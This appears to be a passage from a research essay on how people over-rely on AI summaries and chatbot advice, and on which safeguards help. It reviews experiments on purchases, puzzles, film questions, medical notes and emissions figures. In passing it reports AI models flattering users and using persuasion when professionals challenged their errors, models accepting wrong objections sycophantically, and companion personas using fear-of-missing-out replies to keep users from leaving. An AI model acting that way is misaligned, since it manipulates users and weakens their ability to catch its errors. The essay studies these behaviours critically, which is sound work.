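In the best-known part of the study, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The press release describes the summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely to say they would buy.

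The effect was large in large part because the researchers chose cases in which the summary had drastically changed the review's sentiment, such as from negative to positive. If 2% of summaries reversed a bad review and raised willingness to buy by 32 points, and the rest had no effect, the average effect would be about 0.6 points. Milder changes may also have some influence, so the true average could be higher, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. Participants also only said what they would buy, without having to pay for it.

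The study's 60% figure for hallucination, meaning false content that a model produces as if it were fact, comes from a test about news events, not summaries. The researchers showed the models descriptions of events that took place after their training data ended, each in a true and a falsified version, and asked whether each was true. A model got credit only if it judged both versions correctly, and the models failed on 60.33% of these questions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* incorrectly reports that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the reviews.

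Models had to judge both versions of a news item correctly to pass, so random guessing would fail 75% of the time, and a model that labelled everything true would always fail. The models were also answering from memory about events they had no information on, whereas a model that summarises a review has the text in front of it. The lack of recent information explains only part of the failure, since in the earlier version of the paper, Llama-3-8B judged both versions correctly for only 26% of older news items and 21% of newer ones.

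AI summaries of hotel reviews may be more flattering. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on them, reports that they raised the sentiment by 0.23 on average on its scale, and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels, where travellers have the most to lose. The inflation was also larger for hotels with few reviews. This partly fits the Amazon results. If models tend to tone down strong opinions, good products will sound a little worse and bad hotels a little better. But that alone wouldn't raise the average unless most of the hotels were poor, so these summaries probably also lean positive.

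### Notes of consultations and meetings

None of these error rates can be applied to AI notes, because a conversation is harder to summarise than a document. An AI scribe, which drafts a doctor's record of a consultation, first has to turn speech into text. Meeting software usually also has to identify each speaker. A mistake at either stage ends up in the text that the model summarises.

If a patient says, "I haven't had any chest pain", and speech recognition software transcribes this as "I have had chest pain", the note will record chest pain. A researcher who compares the note only with the transcript will mark it as correct, so an error rate for notes is unreliable unless somebody has compared them with the recording.

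Wrong attribution is also a bigger danger in notes of conversations than in summaries of documents, because most documents have one author. In a consultation, the patient describes and guesses while the doctor examines and decides. If a patient suggests that her rash might be an allergy to penicillin and the note lists the allergy as a medical finding, later doctors may avoid a drug that would have helped her. Meeting notes can similarly report one person's suggestion as a group decision.

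Summaries can also miss decisions that change during a meeting. If a team agrees to launch in March and moves the date to May half an hour later, a summary that relies on the opening of the meeting will give the wrong month. Alessa and colleagues tested for this kind of bias by checking whether a summary resembled the first third of its source clearly more than the middle third, and found that it did in about 10% of cases. The academic who oversaw the paper's peer review pointed out that some parts of an interview matter more than others, so favouring the beginning may be appropriate. It would still be a mistake when a meeting reverses an early decision.

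Omissions are a particular problem in medical notes. If a note doesn't mention allergies, the next doctor can't tell whether the first doctor didn't ask about them, the patient said she had none, or the software left out her answer. The first doctor might notice the gap while she still remembers the consultation, but the manager who missed his meeting had no memory of it to compare with the notes.

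AI notes should be compared with human notes, which are far from perfect. A doctor who types three lines between patients may leave out more than the software does, although she chose what to keep. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier study of clinical texts, which concluded that summaries from the best adapted models, including versions of GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, were preferable to human ones for completeness and correctness. They see their own results as a challenge to that conclusion. Both findings can be true, since a summary may contain every important fact about a patient and still state a research result too broadly. Neither study measured how well a model deals with crosstalk, a strong accent or a patient who mentions the most important symptom at the end of the visit.

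The time that AI notes save depends on how carefully people check them. Suppose a doctor takes five minutes to write up a consultation by hand and one minute to read an AI draft. She saves four minutes if she only reads the draft, but loses time if she compares it with a ten-minute recording. A clinic that reports a four-minute saving should therefore also report how many errors the doctors corrected and how many they missed, because some of the saving may come from not checking. The doctors' confidence in the notes can't replace these error counts, since Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, found that people stayed about as confident in their answers when an AI assistant misinformed them about a video.

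### When the error rate falls

Developers can reduce the number of errors in notes without making the notes safer. Suppose a clinic's software makes 200 errors in 1,000 notes, and 10 of them could affect a patient's treatment. After an update, it makes 80 errors in 1,000 notes, and 12 of them could affect treatment. The software now makes 60% fewer errors, but the risk to patients is slightly higher.

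This could easily happen if the update fixed misspelt names and garbled phrases. Users notice these errors and report them to developers, but few people complain about a sentence they don't know is missing. A garbled phrase also prompts the doctor to check her memory or the recording. If the notes become clean and fluent, she may check them less, as people did with the more reliable machines in the experiments on complacency.

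The BBC's figure, which fell from 51% to 37%, has a related weakness. It is the share of answers with at least one significant problem, so an answer with one problem counts the same as an answer with four, and a missing source for a correct statement can count the same as a wrong death toll. The improvement is real on that measure, but readers would benefit much more if the assistants had stopped getting death tolls wrong than if they had only added links.

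To find out whether the remaining errors matter, researchers have to ask what a reader would have done differently with a correct summary. That takes longer than counting errors, and the answer depends on who the reader is. If the notes that misled the manager had contained 40 other lines, all correct, they would have scored about 98% on a line-by-line test.

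## Why people accept AI summaries without checking them

The manager who missed his meeting could have opened the transcript with one click, but reading it would have taken perhaps 20 minutes, and nearly everything in it would have matched the notes. Most checks of a fairly good summary find no errors, so a reader has to decide whether catching the occasional error is worth the time.

### What a check costs

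A check saves more than it costs if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose checking a summary against its source takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of the errors that matter to the reader. If 5% of summaries contain such an error, and each missed error causes 60 minutes of trouble, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, much less than the 20 minutes it takes.

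If an error would cause 1,000 minutes of trouble, the average saving rises to 40 minutes and the check is worth making. The break-even point is 500 minutes of trouble. A sensible reader might therefore check the summary of a contract but not that of a newsletter, even if the software makes mistakes equally often in both.

The result changes when somebody else bears most of the loss. Suppose that undoing the manager's contract takes 1,000 minutes, of which he works 60 and the lawyers work the rest. A check still takes him 20 minutes and saves him an average of 2.4, but it saves the company an average of 40. If the company's staff read 500 summaries like this every month, 25 will contain an error. Checking them all would take 10,000 minutes and catch 20 of those errors, saving 20,000 minutes. If nobody checks, the company therefore loses about 167 hours a month, although each employee has made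 a reasonable decision about their own time.

An employer can hold staff responsible for the errors they let through only if somebody notices those errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors.

A partial check can be much more efficient. The manager could have searched the transcript for "supplier" in about two minutes. Even if this found only half as many errors as a full reading, it would save the company 20 minutes on average. But he would have had to realise that the line about the supplier was the one that mattered, and the search would have failed if the finance director had said "the contract" instead when she stated her condition.

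Checking can also introduce errors. At the rates above, a careful reader of 100 summaries finds four of the five errors. If she also "corrects" 5% of the 95 accurate summaries, she adds almost five new errors. When most summaries are right, a reader who often sees problems that aren't there can do more harm than one who accepts everything.

### When correcting the AI takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether a little extra work makes people less willing to correct an AI. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures and made some of them wrong. In one version of the task, people who rejected a figure also had to type in the correct one,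 while in the other they only had to reject it.

Beck and colleagues scored people on only the last seven tables, because the first three served a separate test. Four of the seven had a wrong figure and three had a right one. People who had to supply the correct figure accepted more of the wrong ones, as expected if the added effort discourages correction, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

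The extra work made people more reluctant to object, which helped about as often as it hurt. Having to find the right figure may also have prompted some people to look again before objecting. The paper's abstract mentions that people accepted more errors but not that they made fewer false corrections, so someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that the extra work made people worse at the task.

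This experiment is closer to checking a summary than most, because the source was on the same screen. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, so a check was cheap. They still missed a good many errors:

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the digits | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
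| Broke one of the rules for what counts | 31% |

One table, from BlackBerry, had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly, and they would have done much better on that table as a group without checking. Readers therefore need to understand a source as well as have access to it.

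Two other changes made no clear difference. Some participants saw three wrong figures at the start and others saw three right ones, but the two groups did equally well afterwards. If people adjust their checking to the error rate, three early mistakes should have made them more careful, but anyone who overlooked those mistakes had no reason to change. The researchers also offered some participants a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%. An average participant could expect to gain about 7.5 pence from this offer, so the result is weak evidence about larger rewards. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best.

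### Following a wrong answer

Several of the best-known experiments on accepting AI output use short answers to questions and give people no source to consult. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, the pen costs 10 pence, although it is tempting to say 20.

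In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

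People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across the paper's three experiments, when people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed its wrong answer 73.2% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. They inferred which one happened from the participant's answer, counting it as surrender if the participant followed the chatbot's wrong answer and as offloading if the participant rejected it and solved the puzzle. But a participant could have thought hard and still agreed with the chatbot, because its wrong answers were the ones people find tempting anyway.

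For the same reason, 79.8% overstates the damage the chatbot did. People without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 percentage points, and people asked for advice on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would be wrong. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points. So in roughly one consultation in four, a person who would have been right ended up wrong. That is still serious, but it is about a third of what 79.8% suggests.

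Consulting the chatbot was also a reasonable choice. People averaged about 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%) with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, slightly better than they did without one. If they had kept behaving the same way, the chatbot would have helped on balance as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But they couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Access to the chatbot raised their confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

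In the second experiment, people given only 30 seconds per puzzle consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without a time limit, perhaps because typing a question also takes time. The hurried people were not reliably worse at telling right advice from wrong, but an analysis of all three experiments together did find more surrender under time pressure (p = 0.044).

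In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had requested from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback seems likely to matter because it showed people when the chatbot was wrong. Readers of AI summaries seldom receive any.

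Shaw and Nave also propose that AI now works as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, presents their argument that this system influences today's decisions as much as the other two. Seven puzzles with a chatbot on the same screen can't establish that, but they do show that many people will use a chatbot when it is available, and that their results then depend heavily on how accurate it is.

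### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Without any notes, the manager would have known that he had missed the meeting and would probably have asked somebody what had happened, but the notes gave him enough to act on. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments on something similar, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

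The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The table shows how often people declined to answer when they had no money at stake.

| Experiment | How people received the AI's answer | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from the live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, from recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, and they rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
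| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

People usually quote the fall from 44% to 3%, which is the largest of the five. The second experiment had the smallest fall, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged people to guess even without AI. But the figure fell every time, and it made little difference whether people had asked for the advice.

In the three experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people with AI must therefore have given up a right answer, rather than just using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Average confidence, measured only in the second experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

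Marcoccia and colleagues also offered some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer had no effect on pay. In the fourth experiment, people who saw the AI's answers under this rule declined 7% of the questions and got 14% right, which leaves 79% wrong. Over six questions, they would lose an average of 39 cents. People without AI declined 39%, got 27% right and 34% wrong, and would lose about 4 cents. The basic payment for taking part was only 30 pence, so the average loss with AI would be large for this task.

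Money did make people more careful. In the third experiment, it reduced the average number of times they asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised their accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken money's effect on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this.

Participants had to decide based on what they knew, and a person who has often received correct answers from chatbots has some reason to expect another one. The paper is therefore too quick to conclude, from the tool being nearly always wrong, that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a tool they thought reliable. More advanced models were often right about all but the hardest of the six questions. The experiments show that people didn't recognise the kind of question a model is likely to get wrong, which is a different and probably less serious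 mistake than trusting a model after seeing it fail repeatedly. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually correct.

An AI summary of this research illustrates the problem. OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* is an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, on a page that labels its text as AI-generated. In one sentence, the entry reports the fall from 44% to 3%, a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9%, and confidence more than doubling. These figures are all real, but the first comes from experiment 1b, the second from three later experiments combined, and the third from experiment 2. The entry mentions that the advice was flawed but leaves out that the researchers chose questions that would produce flawed advice. It also classifies the study as an incident in which AI harmed people's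 health. A reader could easily conclude that using a chatbot normally cuts accuracy by two-thirds, and would have to read a long paper to find out otherwise.

### Polished wording, links and a friendly voice

When checking a summary properly would take too long, people judge it by what they can see in the text, such as how well it is written. Good writing is a useful clue that a human author knows the subject, because someone who explains pensions clearly has usually learned something about them. But a language model can write equally smoothly whether or not it is right, so the quality of its writing is a poor guide to its accuracy.

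Confidence has the same weakness. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports a 2024 study in which more advanced models gave more correct answers but were also more likely to answer questions beyond their abilities, and people were too quick to believe the wrong answers. This fits the results on film questions, but neither study shows that the confident wording was responsible. To show that, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in both confident and hesitant wording.

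Marcoccia and colleagues did not vary the wording, and they leave three explanations open. People may trust the AI, they may feel that committing to an answer is easier once one is available, or smooth wording may suppress the doubt that would normally make them pause. The puzzle experiments did not vary the wording in this respect either, since the chatbot presented every wrong answer confidently. Both papers often use the word "fluent", but their experiments show the effect of having an answer and do not isolate the effect of fluency.

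Links to sources make AI summaries easier to check by taking readers straight to the relevant page. But a reader who never opens a link may still treat it as a sign that the claim is well supported, even though the EBU and BBC often found links that didn't support the text beside them. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, reports experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun in which people learned less deeply from AI summaries than from web search, and adding live links to the summaries didn't remove the difference. That result is about learning, though, and the links might still have helped people catch more errors.

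The evidence on a warm or human-like voice is also indirect. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic model more than one that disagreed with them. But in the charity experiment by Genç and colleagues, the chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on donations. In the month-long British trial, people found warm models more likeable but no more helpful. None of these studies tested whether people accept more false statements from a friendly chatbot than from a neutral one. This is plausible, since checking a friend's word can feel rude.

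A warm persona could lead people to accept more errors even if it had no effect on trust. In experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, training models for warmth raised their error rates by about 7 percentage points on average. If a neutral model is wrong 10% of the time and users accept three-quarters of its errors, they accept 7.5 errors in every 100 answers. If a warm version is wrong 17% of the time and users accept the same share of its errors, they accept almost 13.

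The persona also matters when a user checks a summary in the easiest way, by asking the chatbot about it. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". A sycophantic model may instead give in to an objection that is wrong. If the manager had asked whether finance had approved the supplier, the chatbot might have praised his diligence and repeated the error. If he had said he remembered a condition, it might have agreed with him whether or not there was one. Either way, he would have learned little about what happened in the meeting.

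### Learning from a summary

The experiments by Melumad and Yun are more relevant to AI summaries than the others described here, though they measured learning and not acceptance of errors. In the first experiment, 1,104 people read about planting a vegetable garden through either Google or ChatGPT, then had to advise a friend on it. People who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter, less varied and less original than that of the people who used Google.

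Because Google and ChatGPT might have provided different information, the 1,979 people in the second experiment received the same material, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview for advice on a healthier lifestyle. Hedrih reports that the results overall supported the idea that summaries lead to shallower learning. In the full set of seven experiments, other people were also less likely to adopt advice written by summary readers.

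Some of this is to be expected, because summaries are meant to save time. A gardener who wants to know when to plant tomatoes loses nothing by learning it in one minute instead of ten, and advice doesn't have to be original to be good. The participants were also paid volunteers whose pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so they may have read less than someone with an actual garden would.

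Shallow knowledge probably matters more when the summary contains an error. If a summary says to plant tomatoes outdoors in February, someone who has read five gardening websites will find that odd, but someone who has read only the summary has nothing to compare it with. If so, relying on summaries makes a person less likely to find an error later and makes every check she does less useful. This is an inference, because Melumad and Yun's experiments, as Hedrih describes them, measured learning and advice rather than error detection.

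A small study suggests that the same thing can happen to a skill, in this case telling real news from fake. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They judged some items alone and others with a chatbot that gave them evidence and arguments in conversation, not summaries. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it was about 15 percentage points lower than before the study began.

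MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as people getting worse at spotting misinformation. The paper's full title claims only that the conversations built no lasting skill at telling true from false. The more cautious wording seems right, because the study was small and used only about 50 news items. Participants may also have been bored by the fourth week, or the later items may have been harder. A group that judged the same items for four weeks without a chatbot would help rule out these explanations.

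Roughly a quarter of the participants felt they were improving while their performance declined. The researchers classed a fifth of them as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from judging for themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance. People later did better on their own if the chatbot had asked guiding questions instead of giving the answer, though this slowed the conversations. MIT News presents these findings as associations, so differences between the participants may explain part of the result.

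### Doctors who edit AI drafts

A doctor can check an AI draft of her own consultation against her memory with almost no effort if she does it straight away. By the end of a day with 20 patients, she may have to rely on the draft for what the first patient said.

In a Yale School of Medicine study described by Axios, first-year medical students used AI-generated drafts to revise clinical notes they had already written. The quality of their notes generally held up, but the AI drafts often left out important details, including how long a patient had had a symptom. That omission can easily affect treatment, since a doctor would respond differently to a three-day cough than to a three-month one.

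The result is encouraging, but it probably helped that the students wrote their own notes first. A student who has written "cough for three months" in her own note can see that the AI draft lacks it, whereas a doctor who starts from the draft has no note to compare it with. The study is therefore better evidence for using AI to improve a note someone has already written than for using it to replace the writing. Two-thirds of the students found the AI notes helpful as a first draft, while 21% thought the tool might make it harder for them to learn to write a good note.

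Researchers can measure how well doctors review drafts by planting errors in them and counting how many the doctors leave in. Counting a doctor's edits is a poor substitute, because she might change the greeting and shorten two sentences but miss an instruction telling the patient to keep taking a drug the patient should stop. In the trial of physicians in Pakistan, researchers planted errors in diagnostic recommendations rather than in notes or messages.

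A doctor has more reason to check an AI summary than the manager had, because of professional duty and the fear of a complaint. But if her clinic fills the minutes that summaries save with more appointments, she will find it harder to spare the time to check.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

People who say they trust AI tend to rely on it more. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The more sceptical participants caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct figures. Because the survey took place a week earlier, this is fairly good evidence that the attitude came first.

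Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. But they measured trust after the puzzles. Someone who has just followed a chatbot seven times may make sense of that by saying she trusts it, so part of the link could come from following the chatbot increasing the trust people report.

Still, how much people say they trust a system doesn't reliably predict what a particular person will do. Skitka's students followed an automated aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. In the film experiments, people asked for advice less often when they could win or lose 10 cents, and 10 cents is unlikely to have changed their opinion of AI.

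A better measure is the gap between how often someone follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In the first puzzle experiment, this gap was only 13 percentage points. In the third, it was about 8 points for the control group and 35 for people who received money and feedback. The gap is zero for anyone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer, though in a survey the first person would probably come across as trusting and the second as careful.

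## Which safeguards work: design measures and legal rules

A safeguard against over-reliance should help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Some only make people more suspicious, so they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

### Scoring a safeguard

To tell these apart, researchers need to measure both the share of wrong outputs that people accept and the share of right outputs that they reject. Suppose an office uses a system that is right 90% of the time, and its staff accept 60% of the wrong outputs and reject 5% of the right ones. Adding a warning screen cuts the share of wrong outputs they accept to 30%, but raises the share of right outputs they reject to 10%.

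| In every 100 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that staff accept | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Right outputs that staff reject | 4.5 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Final errors, if every rejected right output ends in one | 10.5 | 12 |
| Final errors, if no rejected right output ends in one | 6 | 3 |

If staff who reject a wrong output always go on to find the right answer, the screen raises accuracy by 3 percentage points. But if every rejection of a right output ends in an error, that removes 4.5 points, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points overall even though over-reliance has halved. Accuracy stays the same if two-thirds of the rejections of right outputs end in an error. Someone who rejects an accurate summary will usually open the source and lose some time, whereas a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may treat the wrong disease.

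The same screen would help much more if the system were less accurate. With a system that is right only 70% of the time, the screen would gain 9 points and lose at most 3.5. On the pessimistic assumption, it does more harm than good once the system is right more than about 86% of the time. Many experiments on AI advice use a system that is wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, so their accuracy figures overstate how much any safeguard that makes people suspicious would help with a more accurate system.

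Ibrahim and colleagues describe several ways to measure acceptance. The simplest counts how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's, but this includes people who would have given that answer anyway. The "switch fraction" asks for an answer first and counts how often people change it to match the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

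If a man expects a repair to cost £400, sees an AI estimate of £600 and settles on £550, his weight of advice is 0.75.

These measures suit a summary or a long conversation less well. The manager might accept 38 lines of his notes, doubt one and overlook the one that matters. A chatbot can also shift what someone thinks over ten exchanges without making a recommendation. For open-ended uses, Ibrahim and colleagues would define over-reliance as relying on the model and not getting the outcome one wanted. Oddly, a woman who follows a chatbot's sound interview advice but loses the job to a stronger candidate would then have over-relied on it. They also suggest planting errors and recording whether people check the output, which seems better wherever there is a source to check it against.

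### Answering before the AI does

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrate in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

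Users' dislike of the screen matters because they may click through it without thinking or switch to a product without one. A company that picks its designs by user satisfaction will tend to drop the effective ones, much as OpenAI's A/B test favoured the flattering version of ChatGPT.

Users are sometimes right to be annoyed by a forcing screen, because it can take more time than it saves. Suppose a company's staff read 500 summaries a month, 25 of which contain an error that matters, and the screen adds one minute to each summary. If the screen cuts the share of these errors that staff accept from 60% to 30%, it prevents 7.5 errors a month. It takes 500 minutes of staff time to do this. If each error would have caused 60 minutes of trouble, the screen saves only 450 minutes, but at 1,000 minutes per error it saves 7,500. The screen is therefore worth using for documents such as contracts,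 where an error can cause a lot of trouble, but not for newsletters.

Forcing also doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, such people are also more likely to over-rely on AI, so forcing may be least effective for those who need it most.

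The method is hard to apply to summaries because a user would have to read a 40-page report before condensing it, and would then no longer need the AI's version. The Yale medical students who wrote their own notes before seeing an AI draft were doing something close to it, but this took up most of the time the draft might have saved. A quicker version would ask the manager, before he opens the notes, to list what must be settled for him to sign. If his list had included "Have the lawyers agreed?", he would have looked for something the notes left out. This seems especially promising for catching omissions, but it would need a proper test.

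Writing with AI presents a different problem because people often want to work without interruption and there may be no single right answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) changes how the AI is presented instead of stopping the writer, and reports that this reduces reliance. Less reliance is probably an improvement for an apology to one's brother, but not for a routine delivery notice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes an interface that prompts writers to reflect. It also notes that earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice decisions, so their results may not carry over to writing.

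### Explanations and links to the source

Having an AI explain its answers may not help people catch more errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that explanations can make people accept more of an AI's recommendations, both right and wrong. An explanation for a wrong answer gives the reader another reason to believe it, and a language model can write that explanation as fluently as the answer.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only if they made checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. For example, if an AI draws a route through a large maze, a person can check whether the line crosses a wall, but if it only describes its general strategy, she has to solve the maze herself. In another study it cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and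 less still when they saw the complete solution.

One safeguard for AI summaries is to link each claim to the passage behind it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) discusses a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which participants over-relied less on a model's answers when they came with sources. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

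The main benefit is a quicker check. In the earlier example, a 20-minute check saved the manager only 2.4 minutes on average. If a link let him spend just 30 seconds checking the one line he meant to act on, and this caught half of the errors that mattered, the check would save him 1.5 minutes on average. It would then be worth making even if he cared only about his own time.

A link could well have kept him from making this mistake. If "Finance approved the new supplier" had linked to the finance director's words, he would have seen her condition in the same sentence. But if she had stated it ten minutes later, the linked passage would have confirmed the approval and made him more confident. Links also can't help with a decision that the notes leave out, because there is no line to attach one to. They also have to be correct, and in the EBU and BBC's tests they often weren't.

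### Admitting uncertainty

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on an average of 65.42% of answers that contained strong expressions of certainty. It estimated the overall risk of overreliance by multiplying reliance rates like this one by the rate at which a model is overconfident. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, the result was nearly 10%, which implies an overconfidence rate of roughly 15%. The calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on a confident answer when it is wrong as when it is right, so it will overstate the risk for subjects they know well.

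Designers can have AI systems express doubt in their answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect.

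Expressing doubt is useful only if the model does it on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets ten wrong, and hedges on 20. If those 20 include seven of the wrong answers, a hedged answer is wrong 35% of the time and a plain one less than 4% of the time, so readers know which answers to check. If the model hedges at random, about 10% of both kinds are wrong, and the hedges waste the reader's attention. Ibrahim and colleagues report that developers still struggle to compute reliable uncertainty for language models. People who rate replies during training also often prefer a confident answer whether or not it is correct, so training on their ratings discourages useful hedging.

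A more neutral persona might also help here. *Framing an AI with Values* cites earlier findings that people rely more on an AI that uses human-like language or is presented as an expert or a companion in their group. A company that sells a warm AI companion that also summarises documents therefore has two reasons to make the persona more neutral.

### Planted errors and training

An organisation can test how well its staff check AI outputs by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Hunter and colleagues called such exercises "reliance drills" in a 2024 proposal. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage.

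The organisers of a drill know where the planted errors are and can remove them before anyone acts on them. This makes a drill different from deliberately making a machine less reliable, which Bainbridge rejected because operators would stop trusting it. Drills also give people feedback, which they rarely get from ordinary use of summaries. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people were better at judging the chatbot's advice when they received feedback together with a small payment, which suggests that drills may help.

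Small drills give imprecise results. If a clerk catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing it to 10 points either side would take about 90 planted errors. That is a lot to hide in one person's work, but a large department could easily reach that number together. The planted errors must also resemble the ones the software makes, because staff who learn to spot wrong dates in a drill may get no better at noticing missing conditions.

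Software might detect over-reliance without planting anything. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of chatbot use that correspond to over-reliance, as a step towards detecting it live. Software could then warn only people who seem not to be checking, without interrupting everyone else. Such monitoring would also let an employer watch how carefully each employee reads, and many employees would reasonably object.

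Training alone has had modest results. In Skitka's flight simulation it reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and the trained physicians in Pakistan still did much worse when the model's advice contained errors. The physicians' trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it was not enough to prevent this drop in performance. Telling people that they tend to over-rely on AI takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it is a weak reason to skip the other measures.

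### Personas that let people leave

The simplest safeguard against a persona that pressures users to stay is an ordinary goodbye, like the ones Flourish gave in the study of farewell messages. A developer could require this in the system prompt and test it after every update with a few hundred scripted user goodbyes. Fear-of-missing-out replies deserve particular attention because they kept people longest and annoyed them least.

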